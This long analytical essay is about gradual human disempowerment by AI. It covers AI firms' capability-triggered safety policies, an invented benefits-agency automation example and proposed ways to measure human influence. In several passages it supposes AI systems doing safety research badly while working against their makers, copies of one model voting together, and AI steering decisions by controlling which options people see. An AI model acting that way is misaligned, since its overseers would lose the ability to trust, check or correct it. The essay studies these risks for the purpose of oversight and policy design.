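# Institutions for guarding against a slow loss of human control to AI

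## How human control could be lost without a decisive moment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to artificial intelligence (AI), without a takeover. Firms, ministries and households pass work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better at them, and after some years people discover that they can no longer change the direction society is taking. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk is about faster scenarios, in which a very capable system turns on its makers or someone uses one as a weapon.

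In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger, which he called a "whimper", in which evolutionary pressure wears away human potential or human values over a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the danger its current name and makes the fullest argument that it is real. A version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. If the argument is right, safeguards that depend on a clear warning would be of little use against this danger, because there would be no such warning.

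### Dependence on people as a protection

Governments and markets treat ordinary people tolerably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that states and firms depend on them. As co-author David Duvenaud told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A state relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A firm relies on workers to make things and on customers with wages to buy them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Culture depends on people too, since a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to vanish along with them. Even a dictator relies on police officers, who can refuse an order.

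AI could end the dependence of employers and governments on human workers. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do nearly all of those as well, people will have no obvious work to move to. Wages would then stop being households' main source of income, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares this to oil states, whose rulers can do without most citizens' taxes and tend to be authoritarian. None of this requires AI to misbehave, and Duvenaud assumes systems that faithfully do what their operators ask.

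Competition could make it hard for people to refuse to hand over so much control. In an example from CBS News, the head of a hammer company doesn't want to dismiss anyone, but a rival installs robots and most customers buy the cheapest hammer, so the company must do the same or close. Armies face the same pressure from faster armies. People also stop training for a task once they think a machine will soon do it, and the resulting shortage of trained people becomes a reason to bring in the machine. The argument from competition seems strongest where a rival can take customers or territory. A tax office has no rival, so the pressure to automate has to come from budgets and ministers.

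The last step concerns how the economy, state and culture influence one another. Governments can regulate firms and public opinion can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence need not benefit people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Attempts to help people can also backfire. If jobs disappear and the state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI, households can buy food again, but the state no longer depends on its citizens' work for revenue and now has economic leverage over them.

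People might grow richer during much of this gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth but lose their say over what the economy is for, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to obtain necessities. They describe the loss of influence as effectively irreversible and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

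### Collapse after many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, described another route without a takeover. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

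Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. The cyberattack is a large trigger, but under the hypothesis a modest one would be enough once the system is sufficiently fragile.

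Smaller shocks already happen. In November 2026, systems at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were disconnected after a cyberattack that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said was AI-based. People on benefits and pensions went without online access for a fourth day in a row, according to HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*. This is a hardship for some claimants, and it would be much worse in a country where nobody could still take a claim by telephone or on paper. Resilience here roughly means keeping that ability.

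*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares the two accounts. In Kulveit's, institutions drift until they no longer serve people, and in Kasirzadeh's, harms converge and society collapses. For anyone designing a watchdog, the more useful contrast may be that Kasirzadeh's process builds up from harms, while Kulveit's builds up largely from successes. An incident register would record the harms, but it would have nothing to record about systems that work well, which are also the ones people hand more over to.

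### Five handovers at a benefits agency

An invented example shows how this could happen. A benefits agency employs 600 caseworkers, who together decide 300,000 claims a year. Over eight years, its managers pass the work to AI in five steps.

In year 1 the AI drafts letters. Caseworkers still decide every claim and read each letter before it goes out. Claimants get quicker replies in plainer language, and the change is hard to object to.

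In year 3 the AI starts ranking claims by how likely they are to contain an error, and caseworkers look hardest at those at the top of the list. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing something close to this to choose which claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department says staff will always make the decisions. Only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of such tools, so a better ranking would spare many people a pointless investigation. But the group also says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

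In year 5 the AI recommends an award or a refusal, with reasons, and a caseworker accepts or changes it. At first caseworkers reject or change 12 per cent of the recommendations, a share known as the override rate. Two years later the rate is 2 per cent. Agencies can also face financial pressure to use AI. American states face penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and they are spending millions of dollars on AI that looks for mistakes before benefits go out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). A director who turns down such a tool may be held responsible if the state is penalised the following year.

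In year 7 the AI decides and a person signs off. Overrides are now so rare that the agency keeps only twenty officers. Each officer approves about 68 decisions a working day, which leaves under seven minutes per decision, and auditors still find fewer errors than in year 1. A real scheme in Australia gave people even less of a role. Assessors collected facts about elderly applicants, a tool used those facts to set a funding level, and the assessors could not override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. It also reports that a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement rather than replace it had passed only the upper house.

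In year 9 the agency drops the sign-off because the officers were changing almost nothing and waiting for them delayed payments to people short of money. Legislators are already considering powers of this breadth. A New Zealand bill of May 2026 would permit automated decisions on any benefit, according to the Green Party, which opposes the bill (*Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, 2026). iTnews reports that an Australian disability bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that call for discretion or judgement.

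It is hard to say which step was the dangerous one. The last step gave up the most control on paper, but officers with seven minutes per case had little left to give up. The fourth ended most people's practice in deciding claims, but by then the override figures had made the caseworkers look redundant. Ranking the claims seemed the most harmless step, but it determined which claims anyone examined closely. At every step, the managers compared the proposal with the arrangement they already had, and the difference was small and in the AI's favour. Nobody asked a minister to approve the whole change from year 1 to year 9, and the minister might well have refused.

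The invented agency has had no scandal to prompt scrutiny. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for collecting welfare debts, pursued people for money they did not owe, which led to a royal commission that made 57 recommendations. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* argues more generally that early adopters succeed, which encourages others to copy them, and that officials may realise only later that they do not understand the systems well enough to change them.

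If only one agency lost its caseworkers, it could borrow some from other offices. A whole civilisation would lose control this way only if the same sequence happened in thousands of offices and firms at about the same time, so that nobody outside had the skill or standing to correct it.

### Slow, unnoticed and irreversible

Discussions of this risk tend to treat three separate properties as one. A process is slow if it takes years. It is unnoticed if the people who could stop it either do not see it or misread what they see. It is irreversible if they have no realistic way to undo it.

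A slow change can be easy to see. Duvenaud's example is a company that grows more bureaucratic every year while everyone in it watches and complains. People may see gradual disempowerment coming just as clearly and still fail to coordinate against it, so better measurement would not be enough by itself. Fast changes can also be irreversible. A coup by whoever controls an army of robots would be quick and obvious to everyone, and Duvenaud thinks it would be very difficult to undo.

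People may not notice a gradual loss of control, even when evidence of it is visible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this risk in armed forces, where small decreases in human control might escape detection until commanders have already ceded authority. In an economy, prosperity can hide the change. At the benefits agency, the override rate was in plain view, but its fall from 12 to 2 per cent could mean that the AI had improved or that the caseworkers had stopped checking, and the rate alone does not show which.

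The third property matters most. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegation amounts to disempowerment only when people have also permanently lost meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. In year 5 the benefits agency has delegated a good deal of its work but lost very little influence, because 600 people who can decide a claim still work there. In year 9 parliament could repeal the law within a week, but nobody would be there to decide the claims. Even that loss is not permanent, provided that somebody somewhere can train new caseworkers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how it might become permanent: each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its capacity to exercise judgement weakens, which makes the next bypass look more sensible, until people cannot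 contest the decisions at all.

### A forecast, and how soon

A gradual loss of control could still happen soon, and it may take years rather than decades. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, including a 40 per cent chance that this happens between 2030 and 2040. This is his personal judgement and is not based on a data set. Duvenaud expects a slow process followed by a fast one, because a coup becomes easier once much of the military is automated and citizens have lost touch with state institutions.

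All of this is a forecast, because nobody has measured a society losing control of itself to AI. The GDP figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite describe an economy in which people still do most of the work and most of the buying. Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines it in individuals' use of language models, the technology behind chatbots. The paper links this to the larger thesis through a conjecture that teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects human values might outcompete people working alone. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is, and Jedlička objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out the resistance a real society would put up.

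### Institutions that do not wait for an alarm

Precautions are worth considering even if the forecast is uncertain, and some would be easy to take in year 1 but hard in year 9. Kasirzadeh calls for a network of oversight bodies, each monitoring one sector and sharing data with the rest, as financial regulators do. Kulveit and colleagues also want measurement, along with legal limits on what AI may decide. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because people will work harder to get around a rule the more value it makes them give up.

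Four proposals recur below, and few of them exist for AI in full form. A standing monitoring commission is a permanent body that tracks and reports how much influence people still have over the economy, the state and culture. Periodic review requires an organisation to justify afresh, at fixed intervals, the power it has given AI systems to make or shape decisions (its delegated authority). A human capacity reserve is a group of people who stay trained and practised enough to perform, check or teach a function without AI. A reversibility requirement obliges a public body to show that it could return an automated function to human decision within a stated time and at a stated cost. All four are standing institutions, meaning they work continuously or on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything alarming has happened.

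AI companies have mostly built capability-triggered safeguards, which take effect when testers find that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as helping to make a biological weapon. These safeguards suit what the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls crunch time, a short period, perhaps months, when AI can greatly speed up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. A model that drafts letters and ranks benefit claims might not trigger them, because that work doesn't require any of the listed dangerous capabilities.

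## Safeguards triggered by what AI models can do

AI companies design capability-triggered safeguards as if-then rules. A company names a dangerous ability and describes the level of skill at which it would become a serious danger. It then tests new models against this threshold. Models below it need only ordinary precautions. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to tighten its security, restrict what users can do with the model, or stop work until these protections are in place.

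This approach appeals to companies in a competitive market because nobody has to pay for expensive protection until a model has dangerous capabilities. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today may also still agree on what should happen once a model can walk a student through making nerve gas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

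### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's response includes filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with disastrous long-term effects.

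The remaining threshold, automated research, matters most for crunch time. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely. If computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

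In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company could therefore depend on AI for much of its research without doubling its pace, if something else slowed progress by about as much as AI sped it up. This test seems reasonable for detecting runaway self-improvement, but it would be a poor way to detect dependence on AI.

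OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing a High model, and Critical models need them during development as well. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks that April and left it to its usage rules.

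### From company policy to law

Lawmakers have borrowed the design of company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property, in a single incident. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin in 2027.

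In Europe, companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation, so the European code is broader in that respect.

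SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, so the law is only as demanding as the document the company writes to comply with it. Anthropic's document is a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised this framework as weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on AI that the company uses internally.

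### The case for a short dangerous period

The if-then design makes most sense if the worst danger arrives with particular abilities and then passes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she thinks AI will outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Crunch time could start earlier, when AI has automated nearly all the research needed to improve AI. Her default guess is that superintelligence people could not control would arrive about 12 months after that, though she also mentions windows of six months, 18 months, two years and even six years.

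Cotra proposes redirecting as much AI labour as possible during that window from making AI more capable to making it safer. AI systems would study how to keep their successors honest, find and repair security holes in power grids before attackers find them, and speed up defences against new diseases. She would also like developers to pause before going further, since she doubts 12 months is long enough. She notes that the published plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend increasingly on AI to help with safety.

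Cotra describes some conditions under which the plan fails. If AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, people might not notice the window. AI might also become brilliant at AI research but remain poor at everything else, including negotiation and policy design, because those skills are harder to train. The systems might already be working against their makers, which would give them a motive to do safety work badly.

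Some researchers also argue that the risk peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. AI only about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret laboratory, and the companies watching it would have far more force. By the time AI is vastly more capable, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of keeping such systems safe. In between, automated research on capabilities may outpace automated research on safety, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. The argument is speculative, and its claim that risk falls again at higher capability depends on the early systems doing honest and competent philosophical work.

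If danger rises and falls in this way, an expensive emergency measure is worth taking because it would not have to last. But gradual disempowerment has no obvious peak. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to AI that does what its operators ask, so solving the safety problems of crunch time would not reduce the pressure to hand over work to AI, and would probably increase it.

Cotra's proposals for noticing crunch time resemble a standing institution more than an alarm. She wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months or so, even when they have no product to release. She would also track the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, and how much higher-level decision-making companies hand over to AI. The last of these measures delegated authority, though she proposes it only for AI companies.

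### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

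Anthropic still makes some promises to delay. It will hold back if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Both promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic expects it will often lack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarises the change more bluntly, saying that Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

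Critics took this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that people had relied on the earlier commitment and that dropping it will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He also accepts that the original policy led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. For anyone designing a lasting safeguard, the timing matters most. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had become hard to keep, since the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, had not yet arisen.

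Anthropic had made smaller revisions earlier. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The company has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years. Several changes made it stricter, including one that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review. But readers who want to know whether the company is more cautious than in 2023 have to compare nine documents with changing thresholds and terms.

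### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pieces together the sequence of events from the company's filings for its stock-market listing. The sequence shows how hard it is to catch even a fairly fast change. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

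A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. But outsiders disagree with the company about the earlier evidence too. The evaluation group METR, which had privileged access to Anthropic's data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

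Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports with outside review. The company did not halt development, and said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Relying on forecasts has a clear advantage, since a company that waits for results will always act late. But it also makes the decision hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

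### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, though no threshold had required it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

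So a company can be cautious without a binding rule, but outsiders may not be able to rely on this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The blog also found the delay listed as a risk to investors in the company's October prospectus, which means the decision came before Anthropic declared the research threshold met.

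The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers far more than six weeks necessary. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's reply to Amodei, calls the measures a step in the right direction but argues that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the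 competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

OpenAI suggests measuring models by their perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, perplexity is exp(−average of ln *p*). A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores will be hard to compare across laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores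 come from predictions of its own internal code, which InfoCom notes outsiders cannot verify.

A limit on perplexity could therefore be easy to get around. A company could make its models better at real tasks by improving their step-by-step reasoning, while barely changing their perplexity.

OpenAI's proposal comes closer than the older frameworks to addressing gradual disempowerment. Altman and Brockman write that AI should ensure "that people remain in control of the future", as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, and they accept that even a well-aligned system could slip from human control if it far exceeded human understanding. But their remedy is a limit on ability, which would still allow a government to give every welfare decision in the country to a model far below that limit.

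### The benefits agency under a company framework

Suppose the benefits agency buys its AI from a developer with a policy like Anthropic's. The developer has tested the model's ability to help with weapons, commit sabotage and do research. These tests are not relevant to the letters of year 1 or the rankings of year 3, and the policy does not bind the agency, which does not develop AI.

Suppose that in year 5 the developer's newest model crosses the lower weapons threshold. The developer has to act, so it adds filters and guards the weights more closely. Caseworkers might notice an odd refusal when a claimant's job involves pesticides. The safeguard has done what its designers intended, but the override rate still falls from 12 to 2 per cent over the next two years.

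Year 7 comes closest to crossing a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and are moderately capable of acting independently and deceptively. Anthropic expects that it may eventually apply to AI in government. A system that decides 300,000 claims a year and can see claimants' bank details fits much of this description. But the threshold also applies only if sabotage by the system could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe substantially, and one benefits agency is probably too small for that.

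Even if the threshold did apply, Anthropic recommends only that a developer make a strong argument that its AI will not commit such sabotage. The developer could easily make that argument here, because the agency's AI is honest and accurate. Heavy reliance matters under this threshold because it gives an AI opportunities for sabotage, and losing the people who can decide claims does not count as a harm.

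Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold would not help in year 9 either. The officers stopped checking because the AI was usually right and they had little time, not because anyone misused a model to change their beliefs. If the AI later began refusing valid claims, the harm would be spread across thousands of households over months, which is hard to fit into SB 53's definition of a single catastrophic incident. The EU's AI Act does cover the agency, through a rule that depends on what the AI is used for rather than on the model's general abilities. It classes AI that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk and requires human oversight, but twenty officers signing off decisions without checking them might well meet that requirement on paper.

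Anthropic does some things on a fixed schedule, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and commissioning an outside check of its procedures about once a year. A developer that did the same would publish between 16 and 32 Risk Reports over the agency's eight years. These would cover weapons, sabotage and automated research, because Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most pressing and addresses other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects. None would need to mention that the number of people deciding claims had fallen from 600 to 20 and then to zero. The agency's payroll would show the drop, but someone would have to think to check it.

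## Measuring human influence over decades

Payroll records can show that one agency has lost its caseworkers, but no comparable record covers a whole society. To notice a slow loss of human influence, a standing institution needs a measure of that influence that it can repeat for decades without the measure's meaning changing. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted measure exists.

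Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two quantities. *H* is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence. At the benefits agency in year 9, *H* is close to 0 for decisions on claims, but *Q* could still be high, since outsiders might train new caseworkers. Conversely, in a hospital where doctors make every diagnosis but no student learns to make one without AI, *H* is high and *Q* is falling.

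Sienicki and Sienicki define influence as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements AI works under. People can have this without supervising every action. Most proposed indicators measure *H* because it is at least partly visible today. Estimating *Q* means guessing what people could do if they tried, unless something like a reversibility requirement makes them try.

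### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the three systems they discuss. For the economy, they suggest labour's share of GDP and three indicators more directly related to control: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. Governments have published labour's share for decades, but no statistical office appears to publish the others. Banks and AI developers could probably count the purchases AI agents make. Corporate decisions would be harder to count, because if an AI wrote a company's investment plan and the board approved it, the company would presumably report the decision as the board's.

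The cultural indicators are the share of widely consumed content that AI mainly produced, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in how ideas pass from person to person. There is no reliable count of AI-made content, much of which is unlabelled, and no standard way to measure how ideas spread. There is some research on relationships. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, an informal news digest, summarises an MIT study of "My Boyfriend is AI", an online forum with 27,000 members. The study found that most of the romances began by accident and that 25 per cent of users reported benefits to their lives. The forum attracts people who are already interested in AI partners, so the study can't show how common such relationships are.

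To measure human influence over the state, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law unaided. They would also track AI's role in courts, policy-making and security services, and whether voting still changes what governments do. Legislative complexity is easy to measure by counting words and cross-references, but laws were complicated long before AI. Evidence on AI's role in government is mostly anecdotal, such as signs that British MPs use it to help write speeches.

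The best data on human influence are about democracy. V-Dem, a research project co-hosted by the University of Gothenburg, draws on about 2,500 country experts. Its figures, cited in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, show that the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 52 per cent in 2016 (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) to 28 per cent in 2024 (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion), though nothing in them links the fall to AI. People could also lose influence in a country that keeps free elections, if its politicians simply pass on what their AI advisers draft. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he expects something like this and thinks voters would feel better represented at first.

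V-Dem's data also show that very long series are possible. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) presents an index covering 1900 to 2012, so the researchers had to reconstruct most of the early years afterwards. A body that started measuring AI's effects now could record the starting point directly.

### The planned disempowerment index

In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI through society, readiness for human-level AI in 2030, and threats to American democracy.

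Duvenaud had warned that such an index would be very hard to build. To show that a group has lost influence, researchers must define what the group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Suppose a government raises the pension age against most voters' wishes. It may have stopped listening to voters or run out of money, and the decision alone does not show which.

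Metaculus has built a narrower forecasting project, focused on jobs. Its *Labor Automation Tournament* has 93 questions, including what labour's share of American national income will be in 2030 and 2035. The median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are that US employment will be up 1 per cent by 2027, down 0.5 per cent by 2030 and down 4 per cent by 2035, while median wages grow. Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss how far such forecasts diverge from official American projections on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Even if the forecasters are right, a 4 per cent fall in employment would be weak evidence of lost influence, since a bad recession can cause a fall that large.

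Income and property could mislead in the other direction. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. They still missed most of the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. An index of landownership might have looked steady for much of that time.

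Metaculus has also asked more directly, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* By January 2025, 16 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 7.9 per cent, with a range of 3 to 23 per cent. The sample is too small and the range too wide to guide policy.

Duvenaud doubts that questions like "What fraction of humans are employed?" are the right ones. He and a few others are trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They would ask it how likely headlines from 1940 were, check the answers against history, and refine the method. They could then apply the method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. This would let researchers ask about influence in ordinary language, although a method that worked for the 1930s might fail for a decade with no historical parallel.

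### Who can settle a choice

Moon and Boudreaux take a more formal approach based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive between two options if the group must choose the one that all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

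AI could reduce human influence in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In AI agenda control, AI determines which options reach the people deciding.

Suppose five officials choose by majority among ten plans for flood defences. Any three who agree get their way, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, and each official belongs to six of them. If the region removes two officials, any two of the remaining three can decide, and only three minimal coalitions are left. The decision-makers are all still human, but someone trying to bribe or mislead the committee now has to win over only two people instead of three.

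Now suppose that the region keeps all five seats and gives some of them to AI systems. There are always ten minimal coalitions of three, but their membership changes:

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any of ten three-member coalitions can carry a decision. Giving one seat to an AI removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, more than any later seat does. With two AI seats, nine of the ten coalitions contain an AI, and the three remaining officials can act without one only if they all agree. With the third AI seat, people lose the ability to decide alone and the AI systems gain it.

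The table treats each AI as a separate voter. If two of them run the same model and always vote together, they need only one of the three officials to vote with them to win. If each official voted by tossing a coin, the AI pair would win seven times out of eight. Two people who always voted together would have the same advantage, but copies of one model are more likely to vote identically.

Agenda control can leave the voting rules unchanged. If all five officials vote again but an AI shortlists two of the ten plans, the ten human coalitions still exist on paper, but even all five officials together cannot enact any of the other eight. Of the 45 possible pairs of plans, the officials now decide only one. The AI could also get the plan it prefers by pairing it with one that every official dislikes. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle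 of the three because people would never learn about the options AI left out. Human advisers also shortlist options. A minister can ask them for the full list, but this is a protection only while somebody knows what was on it.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux says people might not be able to reverse this, because the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. Identifying this state requires knowing who belongs to the coalition as well as how many minimal coalitions there are. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, but their influence over the verdict is intact.

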